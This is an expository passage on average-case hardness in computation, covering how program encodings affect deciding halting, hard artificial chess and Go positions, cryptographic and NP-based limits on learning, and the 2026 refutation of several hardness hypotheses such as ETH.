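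### Why the encoding matters

The share of programs for which halting is decidable depends on how people write programs down. Consider two artificial languages whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s:

- In the first, a real program of length n must have n zeros in front of it, and every other string halts at once. Only one string of length 2n in 2ⁿ contains a real program, so "halts" is correct for almost every string.
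- In the second, each program ends with a marker, and the computer ignores everything after it. A program whose length is k, including the marker, then accounts for a share of 1/2ᵏ of all longer strings of any given length.

In the language with the end marker, no errorless algorithm can make its share of unknowns approach zero. If one could, that share would eventually fall below 1/2ᵏ, so the algorithm would settle at least one copy of every program of length k. Again, we could decide halting by searching the copies for an answer. Both languages can express every computation, so the difference does not come from what their programs can compute.

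Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that how well an algorithm can approximate the halting problem depends on how programs are numbered. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of numbers *almost decidable* if an algorithm can decide it on a decidable set of density 1, meaning a set whose share of the numbers up to N approaches 1 as N grows. It proves that the halting problem is almost decidable in some universal programming systems but not in others. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for more realistic languages and finds that the share of hard programs often does not approach zero.

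Sven Köhler, Christian Schindelhauer and Martin Ziegler studied the halting problem for a real programming language with only eight commands. They proved that every algorithm that always gives an answer is wrong about at least a fixed positive share of the programs at infinitely many lengths. But for any share δ above 0, some algorithm is wrong about less than δ of the programs at infinitely many other lengths.

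That algorithm has a built-in number a, chosen so that the share of programs that halt lies between a and a + δ at infinitely many lengths and is below a at only finitely many. It looks up the answers for those finitely many lengths in a list. For any other length, it runs all programs of that length side by side until a share a of them have halted, then answers "runs forever" for the rest. Such an a must exist because finitely many intervals of width δ cover every possible share, but the proof gives no way to compute a or the list.

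In *Most programs stop quickly or never halt* (2008), Cristian Calude and Michael Stay show how to compute, for any k, a time T such that a program still running after T steps has a probability below 1/2ᵏ of ever halting. Their proof assumes a computable probability distribution of running times, and any such distribution gives very long finite runs very little probability. Busy beaver numbers show that no computable rule can give, for every program length, a time by which all the halting programs of that length have stopped.

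### Chess and Go positions

No average-case hardness theorem seems to exist for chess or Go positions that arise in play, or for pieces placed at random. But a strong result holds for artificial positions on n×n boards, because chess on such boards is EXPTIME-complete.

1. Make a list of all programs with time limits above every polynomial, and assign one program to each length n, so that every program gets infinitely many lengths.
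2. Define a problem in which the correct answer for each string of length n is the opposite of what the assigned program gives. This problem is in EXPTIME, and every polynomial-time algorithm is wrong on all strings of infinitely many lengths.
3. Translate random strings of length n into chess positions with the Fraenkel–Lichtenstein reduction. A polynomial-time chess algorithm that was right about even one position at every length would contradict step 2.

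Every such algorithm is therefore wrong, at infinitely many lengths, about all the positions produced. The same argument works for Go under Robson's rules. But these positions consist of gadgets that imitate a computation, and no player would reach one.

Evidence about ordinary positions comes only from measurements, such as Haque's counts of Leela's mistakes in small endings. Measurements on other positions could give very different results, as KataGo's losses to ring attacks show.

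### Small circuits that are hard to find

A learner can fail even if a small circuit computes the concept. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant derived such concepts from public-key encryption. Suppose each instance is an encrypted bit and its label is the original bit. Anyone can produce unlimited labelled examples by choosing bits and encrypting them with the public key. A small circuit containing the secret key labels every instance correctly. But a fast learner that predicted the labels of new instances noticeably better than chance would break the encryption.

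Kearns and Valiant used this idea to show that small logical formulas and some simple kinds of neural network are hard to learn if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard. This holds even if the learner may output any fast program, rather than an answer in a particular form.

Such conclusions are harder to reach from NP-hardness alone, because learning concerns typical examples and NP-hardness concerns the worst ones. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) reached them in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* by limiting the number of examples. Each concept in their construction hides the solution of one SAT formula with n variables. An instance consists of a formula and a position i. If the formula is the one whose solution is hidden, the label is digit i of that solution after it has been encoded with an error-correcting code. For all other formulas, the label is 0.

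A learner with unlimited time needs only a few examples, because it can read the hidden formula from an instance that contains it and then search for the solution. Given a number of examples proportional to n, a fast learner can read most of the coded solution from the labels and reconstruct the rest. But if the number of examples grows only like log n, no polynomial-time learner succeeds unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

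In this construction, extra labels replace a search that requires too much computation for the learner. Someone has already solved the formula, and the labels give the result one digit at a time.

Blanc and colleagues also proved a sharper version, in which a learner needs exponential time unless the number of examples is at least a fixed multiple of n. That version assumes that randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve satisfiability. The October 2026 algorithms refuted this assumption, but that does not affect the version for log n examples.

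### When assumed hardness fails

Hundreds, if not thousands, of lower bounds depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes replacing it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced in 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps, for any ε above 0. The October algorithms are not fast enough to refute it. The usual reductions from 3-SAT still work under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, but they give slightly weaker bounds.

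Experts had disagreed about the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Impagliazzo had proposed it with Ramamohan Paturi, while Ryan Williams, another leading complexity theorist, told AFP that he had publicly doubted it (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

The hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths were refuted through the same reductions that had made them useful. Both problems reduce to finding a triangle in a network whose three edge weights add up to zero. That problem reduces in turn to checking whether each of many chosen pairs of points has a common neighbour. Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall that many researchers regarded this last task as one of the most reliably hard in the field. A fast algorithm for one version of it immediately gave fast algorithms for both original problems.

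In the solved version of the problem, two groups of N points are linked only through a much smaller middle group of D points. Counting common neighbours for all N² pairs means multiplying an N×D matrix by a D×N matrix. The reductions need only about N²/√D of the product's entries. Computing those individually takes about N²√D operations, while existing fast methods for the whole product take slightly more than N². Claude's algorithm modifies one of these methods to skip operations that contribute only to unneeded entries, reducing the total to about N²/D^0.063.

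The reductions then give faster algorithms for many other problems, including a standard way of comparing tree-shaped data such as RNA structures. Earlier proofs that finding shortest paths requires about n³ operations still hold, because they cover only restricted methods, such as those that add and compare path lengths. The new algorithm removes the weights and counts triangles instead.

The savings are tiny, as they are for the new 3-SAT algorithms. Ignoring constant factors, n^1.9992 falls to half of n² only when n reaches 2¹²⁵⁰, about 10³⁷⁶.
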